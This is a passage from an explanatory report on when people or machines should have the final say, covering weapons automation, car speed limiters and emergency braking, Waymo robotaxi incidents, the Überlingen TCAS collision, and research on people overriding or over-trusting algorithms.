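People who favour more automatic weapons say that waiting for a human can get people killed. Against the fastest missile in the table, a battery that needs approval would not fire in time, leaving everyone it was protecting in danger. They add that an enemy who automates first will act faster, and that an enemy who can jam radio links will cut off any weapon that needs approval by radio.

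Critics reply that a person with two seconds to object isn't really in control. The person can't check anything in that time and will nearly always let the machine continue, but may still be blamed if it kills the wrong people. The Tornado case is strong evidence for the critics, because the crew that fired at that friendly aircraft had a minute to decide and made the final decision.

The need for speed is a convincing reason to automate missile defence, but not every weapon. In most attacks on fixed targets such as buildings, there is time to check what the target is and who is inside, and a commander gains little by skipping the check. Moving targets on land fall between these two cases. If a drone loses sight of a vehicle, the attacking force may miss its chance to strike, but none of its own people will necessarily die as a result.

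Armed forces could test whether the operators of missile defences can veto a mistaken engagement in practice. They could include friendly aircraft that the computer has misclassified in realistic exercises, without telling crews which tracks are wrong, and count how many of these engagements the operators stop in time. They would also have to count the missiles that got through because an operator hesitated. If crews stopped almost none of the mistaken engagements, the commander should assume that the machine is making the decision and allow automatic fire only where a mistaken shot is unlikely to hit anyone.

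## How far can a car act against its driver or passenger?

A driver usually has far more power over a car than a missile battery's crew has over its weapons. Pressing the pedals or turning the steering wheel hard enough will override most of what a car does by itself. But lawmakers have begun to restrict that power for some drivers, and some driverless taxis now carry passengers who aren't allowed to touch the wheel.

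### Speed assistance and speed limiters

Intelligent speed assistance compares the car's speed with the posted limit, which it gets from a digital map, a camera that reads road signs, or both. Every new car sold in the European Union since July 2024 has had to include it. When the car exceeds the limit, the system may beep, vibrate the pedal, push back against the driver's foot or reduce engine power, depending on what the carmaker chose. EU law requires that the driver be able to exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator. The driver can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

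A speed limiter that drivers can't override would probably save more lives than an optional one. Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate estimated in 2005 that putting speed control in every car in Britain would prevent 19% of fatal accidents if drivers could choose whether to use it, and 37% if they couldn't override it. There is also some evidence from real roads. The Volpe Center, a US government transport laboratory, found in 2024 that limiters in New York City's own vehicles reduced driving at more than 11 mph over the limit by 64%, though city employees in their employer's vehicles may be easier to slow down than people in their own cars.

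Several American states have passed laws that put stricter limiters in the cars of people with bad speeding records. *Speed limiters are moving beyond trucks*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, lists most of them.

| Place | Start | How a driver comes to have a limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | July 2026 | A judge can order one after extreme speeding, reckless driving or street racing, usually for six months |
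| Maryland | October 2026 | Some repeat speeders need one to get their licence back |
| New York City | 2027 | The owner must fit one after 16 speed-camera tickets in a year or lose the car's registration |
| Arizona | July 2027 | A driver can choose one instead of a suspended licence |
| Illinois | January 2028 | A driver who has lost a licence for repeated extreme speeding needs one to keep driving |
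| Hawaii | January 2028 | A court can order one after racing-related offences |
| Georgia | July 2028 | A judge can order one after extreme speeding or reckless driving |
| Washington | January 2029 | Drivers convicted of reckless or excessive speeding must pay for one, for up to 150 days |

Maryland has until October 2027 to fully launch its pilot programme, according to 92Q's *Habitual Speeders In Maryland Could Face GPS Based Vehicle Restrictions*.

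Even these laws leave some room to speed. Arizona Capitol Times' *‘Super Speeders’ law will enable motorists to avoid license suspension* (2026) reports that Arizona's limiter must let drivers go up to 10 mph over the limit for 60 seconds, in case they need to make an evasive manoeuvre. In Washington, drivers can override the device no more than three times a month.

Being able to exceed the limit by 10 mph can matter a lot when overtaking. Suppose a driver on a 55 mph road pulls out to pass a lorry doing 50 and has to gain 200 feet on it. At 55 mph this takes 27 seconds and about 2,200 feet of the oncoming lane. At 65 mph it takes 9 seconds and about 870 feet. A driver who can't exceed the limit should not overtake, but a driver who has misjudged the pass would benefit greatly from the extra speed.

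Arizona's sponsor, Quang Nguyen, answered the charge of "big brother" by pointing out that the driver has already lost their licence and may refuse the device. The better argument for limiters is that losing a licence doesn't reliably stop people driving. Streetsblog Chicago's *Pritzker signed “Stop Super Speeders” law* (2026) quotes a campaign group's figure that 75% of Americans with a suspended licence drive anyway. A limiter would slow these drivers in the car it is fitted to, but not in one they borrow.

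### Lane keeping

UN Regulation 79, which sets steering rules for Europe, Japan and many other countries, requires that the driver be able to override lane keeping with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag hanging from the rim of the wheel. Most adults can apply that force with one hand, though it is well above what they normally need with power steering.

Because 50 newtons is a maximum, a carmaker can make the system easier to overpower but can't make it impossible to overpower. A proposed amendment summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, would let testers measure the force with the car's own sensor or with an external device such as a steering robot.

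The driver described at the start of this report, who gave a cyclist room, could also have avoided the tug on the steering wheel by signalling, because many systems don't steer against a driver who has the indicator on.

Lane keeping seems to prevent serious crashes, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Simon Sternlund and colleagues reported in 2017 that Volvos with lane-departure warnings or lane keeping had 53% fewer head-on and single-vehicle injury crashes on faster Swedish roads without ice or snow. The lower limit of the confidence interval was 11%, and the study didn't separate the effect of automatic steering from that of the warnings.

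### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver hasn't responded enough. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets requirements for these systems in a rule called FMVSS 127. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, even if it can't prevent the collision.

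Most carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with NHTSA's automatic emergency braking requirements, and small manufacturers have until 2030. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed adding two years to both dates. The current dates stand until NHTSA issues a final rule, as Jacob (2026) notes in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, although some of the trade press treated the delay as settled. In NHTSA's early tests of 2025 models, cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

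The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA, reported in January 2025 that automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes, the most common kind, by 49%. It cut crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only 9%. The largest carmakers had already put automatic braking in at least 95% of their American vehicles by the end of 2023, so the rule would mainly make the systems better. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

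Carmakers object that the 62 mph requirement will make cars brake when they shouldn't. To stop before hitting a stationary car, a system must start braking at least

t = v/(2a)

seconds before the impact, where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration. With hard braking on a dry road, at 9 metres per second squared, that is 0.6 seconds at 25 mph and 1.5 seconds at 62 mph. A driver who swerves hard can move the car 2 metres sideways in about 0.9 seconds. At 25 mph, therefore, the system can wait until the driver has no chance of steering clear. At 62 mph it has to brake while the driver could still go around, and perhaps is just about to.

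So the objection has some basis in physics, although it comes from companies that would have to pay for better systems. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French, quotes the head of their trade group predicting that the rule will make cars "unpredictable and erratic". The group sued in 2025 to block the rule, and the case is still open. NHTSA has asked for evidence on the dangers of unexpected braking.

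Vehicles sometimes brake automatically when they don't need to. NHTSA has been investigating some Freightliner lorries since May 2023, after 18 complaints that they braked with nothing in front of them. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, some came to a complete stop in a traffic lane, where the next vehicle could easily hit them. Truckers have blamed shadows from overpasses and guardrails on bends. FMVSS 127 tests for unneeded braking in only two situations, so a car could pass and still brake for a shadow. The car must drive over a steel plate in one test and between two parked cars in the other, without adding more than 0.25 g of braking.

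In many cars the driver can cancel automatic braking by flooring the accelerator or steering away. UN Regulation 152, the equivalent rule in Europe, requires some such way to interrupt it. The American rule is stricter about letting drivers turn the system off, and forbids carmakers to fit a switch solely for that purpose, except in police vehicles.

### Cars that change lane unasked

Some driver-assistance systems control both steering and speed for long stretches, while the driver supervises and remains responsible. UN Regulation 171 has covered them since September 2024. The older Regulation 79 required the driver to start an assisted lane change, for example with the indicator. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) describes amendments, since adopted, that let regulators approve systems that start manoeuvres themselves and omit some reminders to hold the wheel.

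Such a lane change is action by exception. The car may change lanes on its own to pass a slow lorry or prepare for an exit, and the driver can cancel by holding the wheel straight or steering back, or in some cars by moving the indicator stalk.

A driver has little time to object when the car changes lanes by itself. Suppose the car signals for three seconds and then takes five to cross smoothly into the next lane. If the car is 1.9 metres wide and the lane 3.6, it reaches the line about 1.6 seconds after it starts to move sideways. A driver who notices the indicator has nearly five seconds to check the mirror and object, but one who notices only the movement has 1.6 seconds and may first have to take hold of the wheel.

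A proposal posted on GlobalAutoRegs in April 2026 would let driver-assistance systems omit reminders to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. The UN's working party on automated vehicles has also approved a draft that would extend hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres. Norway welcomed the draft's better monitoring of drivers but recorded reservations because it thought the extensions might bring driver assistance too close to fully automated driving.

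The regulation also divides responsibility for obeying traffic law. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, carmakers must design the system to follow national traffic rules when it starts a manoeuvre itself. If the driver starts the manoeuvre, the system only assists.

Automatic braking makes driving safer, but these functions may not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, and its sister organisation studied Nissan and BMW cars in 2024 and found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Those systems mainly kept the car in its lane and at a distance from the one ahead, so the result is weak evidence about unrequested lane changes.

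### When the rider can't take the wheel

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The cars in these incidents had no driver, and the rider was not allowed to steer or brake. According to Waymo's *In-car features*, riders can use the screens, seats and windows, but "all other controls are off-limits". To get out early, they tap "Pull over" in the app or on the screen, and the car looks for a safe place to stop. They can also call support, change the destination or add stops.

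A Waymo chooses its own route, and the company says the car may change it because of roadworks, traffic or the boundary of the service area, or to avoid a busy junction, without affecting the fare. The car makes the turns itself, unlike a phone app, which can only change the directions it gives a driver. It can also stop by itself, in the road if necessary, and the company can end the trip. Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short* reports that Waymo halted a customer's ride because of a planned protest, and that its support team told the customer to get another ride, "probably Uber or Lyft".

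When a rider tells the car to "pull over", the request goes to the same software that is driving. This works well if the rider has changed their mind, but it offers much less protection if the software is causing the problem.

In December 2024 a Waymo taking Mike Johns to the airport in Phoenix drove eight loops around a car park. *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles* (Bacon, 2025) reports that a support agent noticed the fault and called him, but said staff couldn't control the car and asked him to use the app. The agent then tried to get the car to pull over. Waymo said the delay was five minutes and that it had since completed a regularly scheduled software update.

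Students in Tampa had a worse trip on 4 October 2026. One of them told WUSF (*University of Tampa students recall a Waymo ride gone wrong*, 2026) that their car would not make a turn for 30 minutes while other drivers honked. They called support, and just as somebody answered, the car turned into oncoming traffic. It stopped without hitting anything, and the students got out and walked. Waymo didn't respond to the station's questions.

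Waymo's staff seem to have limited authority as well. In a video from Atlanta, an agent trying to free a car stuck sideways across a road said that it was "not taking my suggestion", though Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot* could not verify the video independently. In Los Angeles, a woman called Waymo after seeing three boys sitting on the window ledges of one of its moving cars. According to her account in Los Angeles Times' *Kids sit in windows as Waymo travels through Westside* (2026), the agent said Waymo could stop the car if it identified a threat, but kept telling her that this wasn't the right place, and the car drove on. These are individual accounts, but they fit a design in which staff send instructions and the car's software works out whether and how it can carry them out.

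In May 2026, a Waymo taking Elliot Slade and his fiancée home to San Francisco entered a closed construction lane on a freeway and accelerated. In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, Slade said that the car sped up for roughly 20 seconds and reached 70 mph, with police in the distance, and that nobody at Waymo was answering the phone. He didn't say whether he had tapped "Pull over". If he had, the software that had just failed to handle a construction zone would have had to find a safe place to stop.

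Theirs was one of 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco area that spring. Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. According to the recall notice, quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

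Even after the fix, three Waymos entered a construction closure on one California freeway in November, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped its freeway rides across the country. It filed another recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo says that its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. That could be true despite these cases, because a handful of bad trips isn't enough to work out a crash rate.

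The recalls aim to improve how the car drives, and don't give the rider a quicker way to stop it. An instant stop button would be dangerous on a freeway, where a child or drunk passenger could halt the car in front of a lorry. But a button that made the car slow gently with its hazard lights on, while it looked for a place to stop, would have been useful in Slade's 20 seconds. A phone call is too slow for that, even if somebody answers.

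### Why the driver usually wins

Road law has mostly let drivers override their cars because it holds them responsible for what the cars do. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that most European countries have joined, requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. Since 2016 it has accepted systems that influence how a vehicle is driven if they meet UN technical rules or if the driver can override or switch them off.

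There is also a practical reason to let drivers override a car's speed limiter. If the car's camera reads the 30 mph sign on a slip road while the car is on the motorway, the driver can correct the mistake in a moment with the accelerator. Without an override, the car could slow to 30 and cause a pile-up.

The exceptions are cases where lawmakers trust the driver less than the machine, or where there is no driver. A repeat speeder's record justifies some distrust. The American ban on off switches for automatic braking applies to nearly everyone, but each intervention lasts only a few seconds. A Waymo rider isn't responsible for the driving, so the old argument for giving the person in the car the final say doesn't apply, although the rider is still the one who gets hurt. For now, riders depend on the company and its regulators to act for them, and California's freeway ban came six months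 after Slade's ride.

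## Do people use their power to override well?

Riders in a driverless taxi have little power to override it, but most drivers, pilots and operators have a great deal. They can misuse that power by rejecting the machine's decision when it is right or following it when it is wrong. Both mistakes are common in experiments, and both have killed people.

### The collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last defence against hitting each other. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out how soon each will be at its closest. If a collision looks likely, it issues a resolution advisory, which is a spoken and displayed instruction to climb, descend or level off. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots usually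 fly the manoeuvre by hand, so they can refuse the instruction by flying differently.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a DHL Boeing 757 carrying cargo were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The aviation journalist Learmount set out the order of events from the flight recorders and the controller's tapes. Counting back from the collision:

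- 43 seconds before, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly, and they began to do so.
- 36 seconds before, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed at once.
- 29 seconds before, the controller repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev kept descending.
- 8 seconds before, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb faster. Its crew ignored this too.

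The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both DHL pilots died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

One member of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. Their choice to follow the controller was understandable, because a controller normally knows far more about the surrounding traffic than TCAS does, and this one had given the same order twice. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* notes that the TCAS guide for pilots described the system as a back-up to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first. But the controller couldn't see which instructions TCAS had given either aircraft, and the Boeing's crew reported their descent only 13 seconds before the collision, according to passages of the official report reproduced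 by Code7700.

TCAS instructions come in pairs, so refusing one is much more dangerous than refusing ordinary advice. The planes collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. They would have moved apart if both crews had obeyed TCAS. If both had ignored it, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the descending Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

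Germany's BFU investigators concluded in their *Investigation Report May 2004* that a crew must comply with a TCAS advisory immediately and tell the controller afterwards, because checking first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision. MiGFlug reports that ICAO, the UN's civil aviation body, had already given TCAS precedence over controllers in November 2003. In FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the European air-traffic organisation EUROCONTROL described the exceptions to this rule as fundamentals, such as avoiding the ground.

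### How often do pilots follow TCAS?

Pilots often fail to follow TCAS properly, even under the clearer rule. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of EUROCONTROL radar data from the busiest parts of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. It examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. By the strict standard, based on the aircraft's vertical speed at the eight-second mark, pilots followed only 38% of the advisories that could be assessed. In another 34%, the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction.

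These strict figures, which FlightGlobal reported, count a third of pilots as manoeuvring in the opposite direction to the one TCAS instructed, but most of them probably just hadn't finished responding. The standard model allows a pilot five seconds to react and then assumes a gentle acceleration of 0.25 g. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS tells it to level off would still be climbing at about 550 feet per minute after eight seconds, even if its pilot responded correctly. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that gives credit for a manoeuvre in progress. It lowers the share of opposite responses to 1% and raises compliance to 55%.

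| Instruction | Advisories | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off | 624 | 65% | 28% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| All | 894 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

Pilots were about twice as likely to follow an instruction to level off, which is often something they were about to do anyway. They complied least when flying level. Of 38 aircraft in level flight that received an instruction to climb or descend, 24 showed no measurable response and only two responded fully.

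The radar data don't show why pilots failed to respond. One popular explanation is that they can see the other aircraft and judge that it will miss. If so, they should ignore advisories mostly at low altitude, where aircraft close on each other more slowly, but they also ignored them at high altitude. Another possibility is that the crew knows it is about to level off. Many advisories occur when an aircraft is climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft, and TCAS predicts a collision by projecting the climb onwards. The crew is usually right about its own plans, but it can't be sure what the other aircraft will do.

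Lack of practice probably contributes as well. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5% of pilots involved in these events reported having no TCAS training in the previous five years. Airbus has tried to solve the problem with one function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace and another that helps crews fly them accurately.

### Rejecting software that does better

Pilots have seconds to decide, but people also reject good advice when they have plenty of time. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency algorithm aversion in 2015. In several of their experiments, participants used business students' applications to forecast how well the students would do, and could earn money for accuracy. They chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on a person, sometimes themselves. Before choosing, some saw the model's forecasts and the true results. People's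 forecasts had between 15% and 97% more error than the model's, depending on the task. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than the model's. This is a bad way to choose between them, because every forecaster makes mistakes and the choice should depend on which makes fewer or smaller ones.

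In 2018 the same researchers found that people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Participants forecast pupils' results in a maths test, after learning that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 47% chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points, about 70% did, and the share was much the same when the limit was only two points. A designer could use this finding honestly, by giving people an override that lets them correct real errors, or could use it to make people feel in charge of a decision they barely affect.

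People aren't always averse to algorithms. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that ordinary people gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm than if they thought it came from a person. Their participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail. Someone may therefore trust a machine too much at first, then too little after seeing it make one error.

Little is at stake in laboratory forecasts, but a real business provides similar evidence. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car parts retailer whose software recommended which products to stop stocking. It tested how profits changed when the company's merchants could override the software. Overall, the overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the software's decisions.

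The merchants' results varied by product, though. They did worse than the software on mature and declining products but better on growing ones. Software can analyze a long sales record, such as that of a part sold for ten years, better than a person can. When a part is for a newer car and has a short record, a merchant may know that those cars are just starting to come in for repair. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the result well. A company that banned all overrides because of the average result would also lose the useful ones.

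How well people do compared with an automated system also depends on how good the system is. Columbia Business School describes a company whose sales staff could depart from its list prices. Software that set a separate price for each market could have raised profits by up to 27% over what the staff achieved, according to the analysis. The list prices were much less tailored to each market, so the staff's adjustments made up for a crude system and would have improved a good one much less.

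Companies should still have people watch their pricing software. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall a textbook that automatic pricing pushed to $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for a penny. Almost anyone watching would have overridden those prices.

### Obeying a machine that is wrong

People who watch reliable machines tend to stop checking them. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with 24 non-pilots, in four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in if it missed one. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between more and less reliable periods. Participants who had only the engines to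 watch caught nearly all the failures.

Psychologists call this complacency, a word that suggests laziness, but the participants were busy and sensibly focused on the tasks that nobody else was doing. However, this means that people do the least checking on the machines they have come to rely on.

Being busy only partly explains why people fail to override computers. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students flew a simulated mission, half of them with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. The gauges were always correct, which the students knew, and showed everything they needed to overrule the computer. When the computer failed to give a prompt, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, against 97% for those working without a computer. When it recommended something the gauges contradicted, about 65% of responses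 followed the computer.

Students have little at stake in a simulation, but doctors diagnosing written cases can make the same mistake. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in a 2025 trial. The doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, each diagnosed six cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the others. The trial was small and the patients were fictional, but it suggests that knowing software makes mistakes isn't enough to catch a particular one.

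### Philip Paxson and the missing bridge

A navigation app can be wrong in a way the driver has no chance to check. Late at night on 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was following Google Maps as he drove home from his daughter's ninth birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina. According to his family's lawsuit, described by Schoenbaum (2023), the app directed him over a bridge that had collapsed years earlier. His Jeep fell into Snow Creek and he drowned. The suit says there were no barriers or warning signs (McGraw Hill, *Family Sues Google for Father's Death*, 2023) and that the drop was about 20 feet.

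Paxson could have stopped or turned round at any moment, but there was no warning on the road, so it would be strange to call him complacent. Neighbours, however, had been worried about the bridge, which is on a private road, since 2013, according to WCNC. In September 2020 a Hickory resident used the app's "suggest an edit" feature to report that it was sending drivers over the collapsed bridge. According to emails filed with the suit and reported by Schoenbaum, Google confirmed that November that it had received the report and was reviewing it. The suit alleges that the company did nothing more.

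The family sued for negligence in September 2023. The defendants include Google and the owners of the private road, according to a statement by the family's lawyers, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky, *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners, After Motorist Misguided* (2023). Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the claim. No verdict or settlement has been widely reported since.

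McGraw Hill discusses contributory negligence, a defence that could matter a great deal. In North Carolina, people who were even slightly careless about their own safety usually can't recover anything from a careless defendant. If the case reached a jury, the jurors might therefore have to decide whether a reasonable driver would have doubted the directions. It is hard to see what would have prompted that doubt on an unlit road with no barrier.

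In November 2024, three men died in a similar way in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh when their car drove off a bridge that floods had partly washed away. Police said the men appeared to have been following a navigation app. In that case too, someone could have put a barrier across the road, which would have protected every driver, including those who weren't using an app.

### When drivers know better than the route planner

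Most disagreements with a route are much less dangerous, and the driver often has a good reason. For a paper published in 2019, Briane Paul Samson and Yasuyuki Sumi recorded the trips of 17 drivers, mostly in the Philippines and Japan, and asked about their choices. The drivers tended to accept a recommended route when they were in a hurry, but many otherwise preferred roads they knew. They refused routes that used unfamiliar roads, looked unsuitable for driving or didn't account for local conditions, and they remembered times when the trip hadn't matched what the app had predicted.

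Seventeen people are too few to give a reliable acceptance rate, but their reasons show that a refusal can mean two different things. A driver who avoids a steep, narrow street may be correcting the app's map. Another who wants an easier drive may agree that the app's route is faster and not care about four minutes. The second driver hasn't made a mistake, though a study that measured only travel time would count the refusal as one.

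Delivery drivers test their knowledge of local streets far more often than commuters do, since they may serve the same ones every day. Route-planning software orders their stops, usually to keep the distance or time low. Drivers change the order because they know things that mostly don't appear on a map, such as where they can park, which streets clog up at school time, and which two addresses they can serve from one spot.

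In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a contest to see whether software could learn from these changes. They released records of 9,184 delivery routes from five American metropolitan areas and asked teams to predict the order in which experienced drivers had made their stops. The winners, William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun, found patterns in how the drivers moved between small delivery zones, then searched for short routes that followed those patterns. Their success shows that the drivers departed from the shortest route in systematic ways, because software could have learned little from random departures. But the contest rewarded routes for resembling the drivers' own, so its results can't show how much time or money the changes saved.

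A field experiment in the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba came closer to measuring the losses from overrides. Jiankun Sun and colleagues reported in 2022 that workers departed from the software's packing instructions for 5.8% of packages, which usually took longer. Sometimes a worker knew that an item wouldn't fit as planned. At other times the plan would have worked, but it was fiddly and the worker was impatient. The researchers used both kinds of override to train software to predict when a worker would switch to a bigger box, and to recommend the bigger box from the start. For the packages it targeted, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

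### What makes an override likely to be right?

Overriding a good machine is harder than it looks, because most of its decisions are correct and each of those is a chance to spoil one. Let e be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, h the share of those that the person corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the person wrongly overrides. If every mistake costs the same, the person reduces the total number only when

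e·h > (1 − e)·f

Suppose the machine is wrong 5% of the time, and the person corrects 80% of its errors but also rejects 10% of its correct decisions. Out of 1,000 decisions, the person fixes 40 and spoils 95, so the number of mistakes rises from 50 to 105. To reduce the number of mistakes, this person would have to reject fewer than 4.2% of the correct decisions. If the machine were wrong only 1% of the time, the limit would be about 0.8%.

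A person can meet such a demanding standard by overriding only on evidence that the machine doesn't have. The delivery driver can see that the parking space is taken, and the merchant may know that demand for a new part is about to grow. The Tupolev's crew, by contrast, had only another opinion, from a controller who couldn't see the instruction TCAS had given the Boeing. Before overriding a machine, it therefore helps to ask whether it already has the information that makes its answer look wrong.

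More time helps only if the person can use it to find something out. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute but little information that could have changed their minds. In the EUROCONTROL data, 35 pilots had shown no response to a climb instruction after eight seconds. Four seconds later, 13 of those instructions had ended, and of the 22 pilots whose instruction was still active, 20 still hadn't responded and two had changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction. But the Boeing test pilot who needed more than ten seconds to deal with a false MCAS activation had a problem to diagnose, and willingness to override would not have made up for the delay.

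Feedback is the hardest of these to get right, because people can learn the wrong lesson from the outcome. Fortune (2015) reported on an earlier EUROCONTROL study of more than 800 flights in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action. None of those flights ended in an accident. A pilot who ignores an advisory and lands safely learns that ignoring it is fine, and will probably learn the same thing next time.

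The radar data are less reassuring. Among the close encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski examined, aircraft whose pilots followed an instruction to descend passed an average of 407 feet above or below the other aircraft. The gap averaged 295 feet when the response was too weak, and 60 feet in the two cases where the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction to the instruction. These samples are tiny, with only 18 cases altogether, but a crew that comes within 60 feet of another airliner should be told directly. The *TCAS RA Survey* recommended that airlines use recorded flight data to check how crews respond and then tell the crews what they find.

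A company can also use past overrides to judge new ones. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where software sets most prices and managers can change them. Some changes improved the company's results and others harmed them, and the researchers found that software could predict which changes were likely to help. Zalando could therefore accept those changes and question the rest, as long as it kept checking the predictions against actual sales.

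## When should the machine's decision prevail?

Like a person, a machine with the power to override can make two mistakes. It can override someone who is right, or fail to override someone who is wrong and causes an accident. Billings and other supporters of human-centred automation wanted the person to keep final authority, which guards against the first mistake but not the second. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has argued since the 1990s that authority should sometimes pass to the machine, and that designers need to calculate when.

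### The threshold for overriding

Suppose a machine raises an alarm about something a person is doing. Let q be the probability, given the alarm, that the person's action is about to cause harm H, which intervening would prevent. Let F be the harm of a needless intervention. Doing nothing costs qH on average, and intervening costs (1 − q)F, so the machine should override the person when

qH > (1 − q)F, or equivalently q > F/(F + H)

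Suppose a collision does 100 units of harm and braking hard for no reason does 10, mainly because the car behind might not stop. The car should then brake whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 10/110, or about 9.1%, even if most such alarms are false. If a needless intervention were as harmful as the accident, as it might be with a system that locked pilots out of the controls, the threshold would be 50%.

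It is easy to overestimate q. It counts only what Dekker and Woods call exceptions, so it leaves out dangers the person is already handling. It is also lower when the danger is rare, as it was for the hostile-pilot detector. Suppose a danger occurs once in 100,000 hours of driving and the system detects it 99% of the time. In a million hours, the system will on average meet 10 dangers and give 9.9 correct alarms, and q will depend on how many false alarms it also gives.

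| False alarms | Correct alarms in a million hours | False alarms in a million hours | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per million hours | 9.9 | 1 | 91% |
| One per 100,000 hours | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| One per 10,000 hours | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |

A system with one false alarm per 10,000 hours would give someone who drove for an hour a day a false alarm about every 27 years. Even so, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false, and q would be 9.0%, just short of the 9.1% needed to justify hard braking in the example. Detecting every danger instead of 99% of them would raise q by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the designers should work on reducing false alarms.

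A machine can reduce false alarms by waiting. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) points out that a computer can collect more information if it judges the situation at the last possible moment. Auto GCAS avoids bothering fighter pilots in the same way. Waiting suits a machine that acts by itself, but it makes a warning less useful because the driver needs time to respond.

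In their model, automatic braking prevents a collision if the car recognises the emergency and correctly detects that the driver isn't braking. A warning works only if the driver also responds in time. Suppose the car recognises 95% of emergencies and correctly identifies 99% of the drivers who aren't braking. Automatic braking would then prevent 94% of the collisions. If 70% of drivers responded to a warning in time, warnings would prevent 66%. Both designs would produce the same number of false alarms, but a false alarm does much less harm if the car only beeps than if it stops.

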